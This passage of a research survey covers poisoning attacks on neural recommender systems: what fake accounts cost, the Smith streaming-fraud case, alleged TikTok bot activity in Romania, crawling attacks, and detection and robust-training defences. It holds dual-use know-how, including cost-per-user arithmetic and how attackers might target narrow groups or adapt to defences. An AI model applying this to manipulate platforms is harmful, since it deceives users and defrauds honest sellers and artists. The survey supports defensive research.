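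Attackers can now manipulate the order of clicks, which NCF does not use. They can also manipulate text in recommenders that use reviews or titles, although the measured effects are still small. Semantic IDs also depend on descriptions, so a seller might be able to influence an item's code by rewriting its description. Zhang and colleagues excluded this possibility from their study by keeping all descriptions fixed.

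Conditional attacks also make the usual measurements less informative. On histories that did not end with a trigger, AlignPoison changed the test hit ratio for lists of ten by at most 0.02, and sometimes raised it. A target hit ratio averaged over all users would also change little, even if the target appeared for half the people who had just bought the trigger. To detect such an attack, an operator would have to check what the model recommends after each popular item.

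## Manipulation of recommenders on real platforms

In the experiments above, fake accounts cost nothing and nobody deletes them. On a real platform, an attacker has to buy accounts, keep them open and earn back the money. Two documented cases, a music royalty fraud in the United States and one concerning Romania's 2024 presidential election, give some idea of how this works in practice. Neither the conviction in the first nor the official proceedings in the second have so far established that fake accounts changed what a recommender showed to real people.

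### The price of a fake account

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code from a text message, to tie each account to a phone number. Anyone who wants accounts in bulk can pay a service that receives the code on one of its own numbers and passes it on. Researchers at Cambridge publish the daily price of this service in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in Science in 2025, introduced the index.

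The average prices below come from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). The other columns show what two sets of accounts would cost at those prices: the 302 that Huang and colleagues used against NeuMF, and the 50,000 that, by the earlier estimate, would gain about 8,200 users on a larger service.

| Platform | One phone verification | 302 accounts | 50,000 accounts | Cost per additional real user |
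|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | $24 | $4,000 | $0.49 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $30 | $5,000 | $0.61 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $33 | $5,500 | $0.67 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $36 | $6,000 | $0.73 |

These platforms may respond quite differently from NeuMF, so the table is only a guide to scale. Estimates of the typical price also vary. The index's description gives a figure of around 50 cents, while The Jerusalem Post reports that throwaway numbers usually cost less than 30 cents. Prices are higher for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see a person's number, than for the platforms in the table. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

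The price of verifying a fake account also varies by country. According to the University of Cambridge, it is almost as low for accounts used in the United States or Britain as in Russia, but high in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. Phone number rules that have nothing to do with recommenders can therefore make an injection attack more expensive.

The phone check is only part of the cost, since an attacker may also have to pay for the fake account's activity. The index's description cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A fake like costs nine times as much as a fake view, and a fake comment 450 times as much. On a shopping site whose recommender learns from purchases, the attacker would have to buy something with each account, which could cost far more than the verification.

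### When an attack would pay

Whether promoting an item is worthwhile depends on what people do when they see it. Suppose each additional person costs the attacker *c* in fake accounts, buys the item with probability *p*, and brings in a profit of *m* when they buy. The attack then makes money if

*p* × *m* > *c*

*c* is about 73 cents, based on Amazon's price for phone verification and the MovieLens-1M results. The seller therefore needs a profit of more than $73 on each sale if one person in a hundred buys, or about $15 if one in twenty does.

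The laboratory results do not show whether attacks are profitable, because the estimated cost of reaching an additional person differs by a factor of about 100 between two data sets. On the small set of Amazon videos that Chen and colleagues used, each fake account put the target in front of about 16 more people. Each additional person would then cost less than one cent to reach, and even a cheap product could cover that. The estimates for both data sets include only the cost of the phone check.

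Attackers can also have motives other than sales. A political campaign may want attention that brings in no money, and a musician earns a small royalty each time someone plays a song. Faking plays is much easier than earning back the money spent to reach real listeners. At half a cent per play, a listener who cost 73 cents to reach would have to play the song 146 times before the attacker broke even.

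### Michael Smith's automated listeners

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, made millions of dollars by using automated accounts to play songs he owned. He allegedly ran the accounts from about 2017 to 2024 on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music.

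The fraud relied on how these services pay royalties. A service generally sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides it in proportion to streams. If the pool is *P*, real listeners produce *S* streams and bots produce *b*, the owner of the bots' songs receives

*P* × *b* / (*S* + *b*)

For example, if the pool is $1 million and there are 199 million real streams, a million fake ones earn $5,000, or half a cent each. The pool stays the same size, so the $5,000 comes out of the payments to everyone else.

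In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of the income from his 1,040 accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, he expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Reaching one more MovieLens-1M user through NeuMF took roughly six accounts. At about $3.18 each, six of Smith's accounts would have earned $19 a day from their own streams, even if the songs reached no other listeners.

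The operation later grew. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, a daily rate about four times that in the 2017 email. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per stream, somewhat less than the original estimate.

Smith's accounts were expensive because they needed paid subscriptions. Between about 2020 and 2023, he put more than $1.3 million into the debit cards that paid for them. He had up to 10,000 active accounts at a time, so he spent about $130 for each account he had at the peak, more than 1,000 times the price of a phone verification for TikTok. A subscription fee would make most of the laboratory attacks too expensive, but Smith could afford it because each account earned more than it cost.

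Smith also needed a huge number of songs, because a song with too many streams attracted attention. From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of tracks, which its chief executive described in an email as "instant music". He gave them randomly generated titles and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

### Payment counts and learned associations

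Smith manipulated the count that determined payments. He admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud, an offence that did not depend on any change in what other people heard. His method was also close to the opposite of a promotion attack. Such an attack concentrates fake activity on the item being promoted, whereas Smith spread his streams thinly so that no song would stand out.

The streams could still have affected recommendations if the services trained on them. However, the bots were set up to play Smith's songs, not filler items, so in a model like GMF their accounts would mostly have linked his songs to one another. This is an inference from how such models learn. The bots might have had more effect on a chart or on a recommender that favours popular songs.

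Smith also tried to sell fake streams to other musicians. Their songs could have had both real and fake listeners, which could have made a recommender more likely to suggest them to similar people. The indictment describes these offers as an unsuccessful attempt to find enough music for the scheme, so they provide little evidence about the effect on recommendations.

Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. The indictment put the proceeds at more than $10 million. Smith agreed to forfeit less, $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs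 streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

Music Business Worldwide describes a similar case in Denmark, where a court sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the streams of 689 tracks. These cases show that people run fake accounts on a large scale for years when the reward is direct, but they don't show whether people would do the same to influence a recommender, where the reward is less certain.

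### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

The allegations in Romania come closer to manipulating a recommender. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), the Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents about massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, including claims that bot networks had amplified the campaigns.

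That same December, the European Union opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, its law on the duties of online platforms. The proceedings concern whether TikTok met its obligation to guard against election interference. The case was still open in October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence, and that other European elections might supply more evidence. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

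If the allegations are correct, the bots manipulated popularity signals, such as views, likes and comments. A fake like raises the count shown under a video, which may persuade people to watch, and it may also enter the data that the recommender uses to decide who should see the video next. Someone who pays €10 for 10,000 likes gets a higher visible count, but the platform may not use those likes when it makes recommendations.

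The allegation combines several claims that need different evidence. The claim that covert networks were active has reasonable support, because TikTok reported removing six in 2024 that specifically targeted Romanian audiences. But that number does not show how large the networks were, whom they supported or how much they achieved before their removal.

It is harder to show that the networks changed TikTok's recommendations. A candidate's videos might spread because bots liked them, because real people liked them, or because bots promoted them early and real people then spread them further. Separating these explanations would require comparing the recommendations people received with those the same system would have made without the fake activity. Researchers can do this in a laboratory by retraining the model without the fake profiles. For TikTok, they would need the company's records and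 a working copy of its system from November 2024.

Even good evidence that recommendations changed would not show that the changes affected votes. Regnier said the Commission's aim was to ensure that the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should have won. The proceedings may therefore end with a finding about TikTok's precautions without establishing what effect the bots had.

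On 6 November 2026, in a separate case, the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender, the first time it had considered that a social network's recommendation system might break the Digital Services Act, according to Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026). The findings, also covered in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), concern the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the system keeps showing people more of the same kind of video they have already watched. They are about how the recommender responds to real users' own behaviour, so they are not evidence that outsiders manipulated it during the election.

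### What an outsider can learn by crawling

Bots that play their owner's songs or like a candidate's videos don't need data on what other users have chosen. The more sophisticated laboratory attacks rely on such data, and their designers often assume that the attacker can collect it from public pages. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested whether an outsider could collect enough of it to attack successfully.

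The attacker starts knowing nothing about the site and gathers data by crawling it. A program opens the target item's page, finds the users who rated it, opens some of their pages to find other items they rated, and repeats the process with those items. Sites try to prevent crawling by asking visitors to prove they are human or by blocking their IP addresses, so the attacker wants to learn as much as possible from few pages.

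Choosing pages at random worked poorly. Opening the page with the most links from pages already visited worked much better, because popular films lead to many users and active users lead to many films. A version that used the total number of ratings worked better still. Some sites show this number before a visitor opens the item's page, as Booking.com does with hotel review counts in its search results. On the smaller data sets, these two strategies almost always uncovered more than 60% of the network of users and items.

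Aiolli and colleagues then used the crawled data to build fake profiles for hand-made attacks, including the random, average and bandwagon attacks. The attacks targeted a standard nearest-neighbour recommender. They stopped the crawl after 0.5% of the user and item pages and set the attack size at 5%.

| Data set | Users | Items | Pages in the crawl | Result with crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
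| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 18 | Attacks worked, except after random crawling |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 98 | No attack worked |
| Netflix | 480,188 | 17,770 | 2,490 | No attack worked |

The page counts are 0.5% of the users and items combined. Attacks also failed on the other large data sets, Goodreads (a book site) and MovieLens-20M. On the three smaller sets for which Aiolli and colleagues give detailed results, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, which in most cases was not enough to put the target in the top 10. They conclude that crawling alone does not give an attacker enough information to succeed in practice.

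The conclusion seems right for these attacks, but missing data may not be the main reason they failed. On BookCrossing, no attack worked even with all the ratings, so a complete crawl would not have helped. For the largest data sets, Aiolli and colleagues report only that attacks based on crawled data failed, so it is unclear whether complete data would have helped. FilmTrust is small and relatively dense, and they point out that real services are usually large and sparse.

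The crawls were also short. On the small data sets, 0.5% amounted to fewer than 100 pages, which a patient person could open by hand. Aiolli and colleagues argue that 0.5% is generous because a real attacker would see a smaller share of a large site, which is true of a site with hundreds of millions of pages. When Huang and colleagues hid 70% of the MovieLens-1M ratings from their attacker, the attack on NeuMF was almost as effective, but the attacker still had about 300,000 ratings. No one has tested the poison model with data from a realistic crawl, and it might do better than the hand-made attacks.

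Crawling did help to identify a user's or item's nearest neighbours. Using only the crawled pages, Aiolli and colleagues could identify up to 90% of them on a small data set and up to 65% on a medium-sized one. A competitor could use this information to improve its own recommendations without adding any fake accounts.

### How platforms differ from the laboratory

Listening and viewing histories on music and short-video services are usually private, so an attacker can't collect the data that laboratory experiments assume is public. The attacker could still use popular items as filler in fake profiles, ask a language model which items go together, or open a few accounts and watch what the service recommends to them. These methods don't require a crawl, but experiments have tested them mainly on small data sets.

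Attackers also know less about the algorithm than researchers usually assume. Smith could predict his income because the same simple rule for dividing royalties applied to every stream. It is harder to predict how much a fake click will raise an item on a large platform, where one model picks the candidates and another ranks them. An attacker who sees no effect would not know whether the profiles were badly designed, the platform had filtered them out, or the model had not retrained yet.

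Account checks raise the cost of an attack. If a platform removes nine out of ten fake accounts before they enter the training data, an attacker who needs 302 has to open 3,020. Those would cost only about $332 at TikTok's price for a phone verification, but about $393,000 at the $130 that Smith spent per account. Deleting fake accounts therefore deters attackers far more when each account requires a paid subscription or a purchase than when new ones are nearly free.

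Checks also fail in practice. In 2018 one of Smith's distributors told him that several services had reported streaming abuse and that it planned to withdraw his releases. In March 2019 one of the streaming platforms concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied it both times, and the scheme continued for about five more years. The companies had evidence against particular releases but did not shut down the whole operation. An experiment is too favourable to the attacker if it assumes that every fake account survives, and too favourable to the defender if it assumes that a platform removes every account it has reason to suspect.

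Most experiments also train the victim model only once. Repeated retraining can amplify an attack if real people click on the promoted item. If they ignore it, a platform that records what it showed them can learn that the item was a poor suggestion, which can weaken the attack. NCF cannot learn this, because ignored and unseen items are both zeros in its data.

The largest difference may be in scale. Smith's 10,000 accounts, spread over several services, would be only 0.01% of the users of a platform with 100 million. Even IndirectAD, which needs relatively few fake accounts, had only a small effect at 0.05%. An attack size of 5% on such a platform would require 5 million accounts, and phone verification alone would cost about $550,000 at the TikTok price. An attacker with a smaller budget would probably do better to target a narrow group, such as the audience for one kind of product or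 the speakers of one language, where a few thousand accounts make up a larger share of the data.

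## Detection and robust training tested against fake profiles

An operator can try to delete fake accounts before training, or train the model so that any that remain do less harm. Researchers have tried both on NeuMF. A smaller body of work proves limits on how much damage a given number of fake accounts can do, whatever they click.

### A detector that uses star ratings

Huang and colleagues tested their NeuMF attack against a detector on MovieLens-100K. The operator still has the star ratings there, although NeuMF trains only on ones and zeros. The detector calculates five numbers for each account. Four of them measure how far the account's ratings lie from each film's average. One of these is

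(1/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*ᵢ| / *c*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of films the account has rated, *y*ᵢ is its rating of film *i*, *ȳ*ᵢ is the film's average and *c*ᵢ is the number of ratings the film has. Five stars for a film that averages three adds 2/5 = 0.4 to the sum if the film has five ratings, but only 0.004 if it has 500. Top ratings for obscure films therefore stand out. The fifth number compares the films to which the account gave its highest rating with everything else it rated.

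A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses these numbers to pick out suspicious accounts. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, on 300 real users and 300 fake ones. The detector then flags as likely targets any films with more than four top ratings from suspicious accounts. It clears any suspicious account that gave none of these films a top rating.

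The table shows the results at an attack size of 5% for random target films, whose average hit ratio was 0.0025 before any attack.

| Attack | Fake accounts missed | Real users wrongly flagged | Target hit ratio, no detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.0081 | 0.0019 |
| MF attack | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0090 | 0.0031 |
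| Poison model | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.0151 | 0.0067 |

The detector nearly cancels the three older attacks, and its error rates on them stay below 5% at most attack sizes. Against the poison model, it removes about 36 of the 47 fake accounts but also about 122 of the 943 real users, so roughly three out of four deleted accounts belong to real users. Removing these accounts reduces the number of additional users who see the target from about 12 to about 4.

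Looking for likely targets clears few of the wrongly suspected users, lowering their share only from 14.1% to 12.9%. This is probably because 133 real users together give many ordinary popular films more than four top ratings, so the detector mistakes those films for targets.

The number of real users wrongly flagged hardly depends on the size of the attack. With about five fake accounts, the detector still flags about 120 real users and misses 38% of the fakes. At the same rate, a service with a million users would flag about 129,000 real people. Excluding flagged users from the training data is milder than closing their accounts, but NCF learns a user's embedding only in training, so it couldn't make personal recommendations for them.

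These results probably overstate how well the detector works. Each classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same attack it was tested on, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* points out that data with known fake users is hard to get in production systems. The classifiers' false-alarm rates also correspond to whole numbers of users out of 943, so they seem to include the 300 real users from the training set, and a classifier usually does better on examples it has already seen.

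The method also needs star ratings, which is a more basic problem. In the Last.fm data every interaction is a 1, so no rating deviates from any average and all five numbers are zero for every user. NCF was designed for clicks and views, so this detector cannot work on much of the data NCF is meant for. Huang and colleagues mention registration details, users' written content and social connections as other sources of evidence, but had none of these to test.

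### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training leaves fake accounts in the data and tries to make the model less sensitive to them. He, He and colleagues (2018) brought it to recommenders in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, a year after Xiangnan He introduced NCF. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) credits them with the first such framework in the field. They found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an MF model's embeddings badly damaged its rankings, and took this as a sign that the model might also predict new choices poorly.

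Their method, adversarial personalized ranking (APR), minimises

*L*(Θ) + λ *L*(Θ + Δ)

where *L* is the pairwise training loss, Θ stands for all the embeddings, and Δ is the shift that raises the loss most without exceeding a length of ε. The weight λ sets how much the shifted model counts. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes this as a game in which one player chooses embeddings to lower the loss and the other chooses shifts to raise it.

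In the earlier dot-product example, the user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), and the two films at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9) score 0.75 and 0.27. If the user watched the first film but not the second, the pairwise loss is −log σ(0.75 − 0.27) = 0.48. Moving each of the three embeddings by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss fastest changes the scores to 0.63 and 0.40 and raises the loss to 0.59. With λ = 1, the total loss is 1.07, so training pushes harder to widen the gap between the films, even though their order was already right.

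Zhang and colleagues explain that this might help against fake profiles because the profiles do their damage by moving embeddings, and a model that tolerates shifted embeddings should tolerate some fakes. However, APR prepares the model for the shift that most harms its rankings as a whole, whereas a promotion attack moves one item in a direction that raises its ranking. The fake clicks also count as correct answers in *L*, so adversarial training may make what the model learns from them more robust too.

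Zhang and colleagues support the argument with a theory of a much simpler recommender, with a single item that each user either likes or dislikes. They prove that, after some ordinary training, a pass of adversarial training leaves fewer wrong predictions than another ordinary pass would, with or without fake users, as long as the shifts are not too large. Part of this advantage is faster learning. Their formula for the improvement contains a factor of 1 + λ, which would remain even if the shifts had zero length, because the loss would then count every example 1 + λ times.

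The theory also treats fewer errors as greater resistance to attack, but Lam and Riedl found in 2004 that an attack can successfully promote an item while hardly changing overall accuracy. In addition, a model with only one item cannot show whether the target overtakes its competitors.

In their theoretical analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger shifts, so their improved version, PamaCF, adjusts the size of the shift to each user. A user with an embedding of average length gets half the maximum shift, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 73% of it. They derived this rule for models that score by dot product, so the theory does not justify using it with NeuMF's hidden layers.

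### Robust training on NeuMF

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless tested PamaCF on NeuMF, using Gowalla check-ins from 29,858 users at 40,981 venues. They added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones to promote five venues that appeared in nobody's top 50. The attackers had no access to the model's structure or parameters. The table shows target hit ratios for lists of 50, averaged over five runs. Its last column gives recall (the share of a user's held-out venues that appear in the top 20) without an attack.

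| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | Poison model | Tang and colleagues' attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404% | 0.887% | 0.047% | 0.210% | 9.93% |
| StDenoise | 0.468% | 0.898% | 0.060% | 0.194% | 10.21% |
| GraphRfi | 0.241% | 0.485% | 0.041% | 0.248% | 9.82% |
| APR | 0.094% | 0.477% | 0.046% | 0.426% | 10.02% |
| PamaCF | 0.074% | 0.168% | 0.032% | 0.186% | 10.26% |

StDenoise filters out interactions that look like noise, but it gives little or no protection. GraphRfi, a detector trained on examples of the random attack, weakens that attack and the bandwagon attack but not the one by Tang and colleagues. This is consistent with the common concern that detectors recognise only the kinds of attack they were trained on.

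PamaCF has the lowest hit ratio in every column. Under the bandwagon attack, it reduces the number of users who see an average target from about 265 to about 50. But for the two optimized attacks, its improvement over no defence is smaller than the variation between runs. APR helps a great deal against random profiles, but under Tang and colleagues' attack it raises the number of users who see the target from about 63 to about 127.

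Tests with plain MF on the same data raised similar concerns. APR raised the average success of three of the four attacks. SharpCF, the method from *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, raised the success of all four, although it also increased recall from 11.35% to 13.20%. A method can therefore improve recommendations without improving resistance to promotion, contrary to what the one-item theory assumes. PamaCF reduced the success of all four attacks and raised recall to 13.48%.

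Adversarial training often reduces accuracy in image recognition. It does not seem to do so here, but the size of the gains is doubtful. With the graph model LightGCN, PamaCF improves NDCG by 24% without fake users but by only 1% with the poison model's fake users. The difference comes from the undefended LightGCN, whose NDCG is 22% higher with the fake users than without them. Fake users should not improve recommendations that much, so the undefended runs may have used different settings. On NeuMF, the gain in recall is about as large as the variation between runs.

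The results without defenses also bear on whether depth makes recommenders easier to manipulate. Random and bandwagon profiles did much better on NeuMF than on MF, where they reached 0.148% and 0.120% of users. The two optimized attacks did better on MF, with 0.201% for the poison model and 0.246% for Tang and colleagues' attack. Oddly, with some 300 accounts the poison model reached only about 14 NeuMF users, far fewer than random profiles did, even though Huang and colleagues designed it for NeuMF. The attackers had no access to the victim model, which may explain some of this.

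Other versions of robust training change which users are protected or what data the model learns from. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang and colleagues concentrate protection on the users attacks are most likely to affect, to avoid harming recommendations for the rest. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* trains three models together and adds their high-confidence predicted ratings to the sparse real data. Using more models would make the added ratings more reliable but would lengthen training.

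### Finding fakes by how quickly the model learns them

*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI conference AAAI, makes the most striking claim for any defence. It reports reducing the effect of 12 attacks on graph-based recommenders to zero without any labelled examples of fake users.

In tests with nine attacks, Mu and colleagues found that LightGCN's loss fell faster on fake data than on real data. They suggest that this is because fake users are few and resemble one another. Their method therefore picks out the 0.5% of accounts with the lowest loss after five passes through the data. In one test, all of these accounts were fake. The method then uses PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, to rank the items these accounts clicked, so that the items with the most clicks from the group count as the likeliest targets. The probability that a user in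 the full data set is fake is the average score of the items that user clicked.

The second stage retrains the recommender, giving suspected fakes little or no weight when LightGCN mixes user and item embeddings. It also adjusts the additional training task in models such as SGL and SimGCL.

The tests used 5% fake users and five unpopular targets. On LightGCN with MovieLens-1M, the attacks raised the target hit ratio for lists of 50 from zero to at most 0.0029, or about 18 of the 6,040 users. This left little damage to undo. The attacks did far more damage to models with the additional training task, with hit ratios of up to 0.095. Trust-GRS brought all of these hit ratios back to zero. Xie and colleagues had found SGL and SimGCL harder to manipulate than LightGCN, but they used a fifth as many fake users and different attacks.

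The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Enough fake users.** On MovieLens-1M, 0.5% of accounts is about 30. If an attacker has only six fake accounts, at least 24 of the 30 must be real, and the items they share may simply be popular.
- **Some item is fake.** The calculation always gives the highest-ranked item a fake probability of 1, even if nobody has attacked. Mu and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on clean data, but an honest item could still lose its audience.
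- **The target has no audience to lose.** Every target started at zero, so a return to zero counts as complete success. The tests don't show whether a product with real customers would keep them after an attack.
- **The operator can choose a good threshold.** Without a cut-off for treating items as fake, the three strongest attacks still had some effect on MovieLens-1M. A stricter cut-off stopped them but could reduce recommendation accuracy by up to 31%.

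Deleting the accounts with the lowest loss worked less well. Even when Mu and colleagues removed enough data to cut accuracy by up to 41%, the recommender still suggested the targets. They did not test Trust-GRS on NCF, which has no mixing step to adjust. An operator could still look for accounts that NCF learns unusually quickly.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the experiments above, the attackers did not tailor their profiles to the defence. Huang and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt to their detector, but they did not test it on adapted profiles. Mu and colleagues propose future work on attacks whose fake data is harder to tell from real data during training. An attack such as AGAS, which adjusts to the recommendations its accounts receive, might even evade a service's defence without the attackers knowing which defence it uses.

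Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe a cat-and-mouse game in which each new defence stops existing attacks until someone designs an attack to break it. They tried to end it with a proof that covers every possible attack, including those by an attacker who knows all the data, the algorithm and its parameters.

### What a guarantee covers

PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users. Each recommender votes for one item per user in its sample, and the ten items with the most votes form that user's list. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, so the fakes cannot influence the recommenders trained on those samples. Jia and colleagues prove that at least *r* of the ten items on a user's original list will remain after any attack with up to *e* fake users. The value of *r* differs between users and shrinks as *e* grows.

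On MovieLens-100K, with 200 users per sample, the guarantee can cover at most ten fake accounts. In the best case, every sample without fakes votes for the same film. To push that film off a list of ten, the attacker needs ten other items with at least as many votes each, which becomes possible once the samples with fakes outnumber those without by ten to one. The share of a real user's samples that contain no fakes is 79% with one fake account, 31% with five and 9% with ten. With eleven, the samples with fakes outnumber the rest by more than ten to one.

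The table shows the largest number of fake users for which Jia and colleagues' theorem could guarantee at least one item. They used the smaller samples by default for guarantees and the larger ones for their main accuracy comparison.

| Data set | Users per sample | Most fake users | Share of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 200 | 10 | 1.1% |
| MovieLens-100K | 300 | 6 | 0.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 500 | 27 | 0.4% |
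| MovieLens-1M | 1,000 | 13 | 0.2% |

Real votes are divided among many films, so in practice the guarantees cover fewer fake users. The 5% attacks on NeuMF used 47 and 302 fake users, far beyond these limits. Any guarantee against that many would require training each recommender on only about 50 people. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that smaller samples give more protection but less accurate recommendations.

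Accuracy hardly suffers at the sample sizes they chose. They measured precision, the share of the ten recommended films that the user had rated in the held-out data. For an item-item system, precision went from 0.331 to 0.333 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.270 to 0.263 on MovieLens-1M. For MF with pairwise training, it rose slightly on MovieLens-100K and from 0.324 to 0.363 on MovieLens-1M. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the standard setting trains 100,000 recommenders. They used only 1,000 on a set of 10 million ratings because each one took longer to train.

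The proof allows each fake user to rate every film in the catalogue, behavior that would be easy to notice. Jia and colleagues expect that limiting each account's activity would strengthen the guarantees. The calculation also needs initial data free of fakes, which an operator may not have.

The guarantee also does not cover promotion. Even if nine of the ten original items are certain to stay on every user's list, an attacker could still put the target in the tenth place for everyone, a target hit ratio of 100%. Jia and colleagues do not limit how many users a promoted item can reach, and leave that problem to future work. Their theorem applies to any underlying recommender, including NCF, but they tested it only with the item-item system and MF. Using it with NeuMF at the standard setting would mean training 100,000 neural networks.
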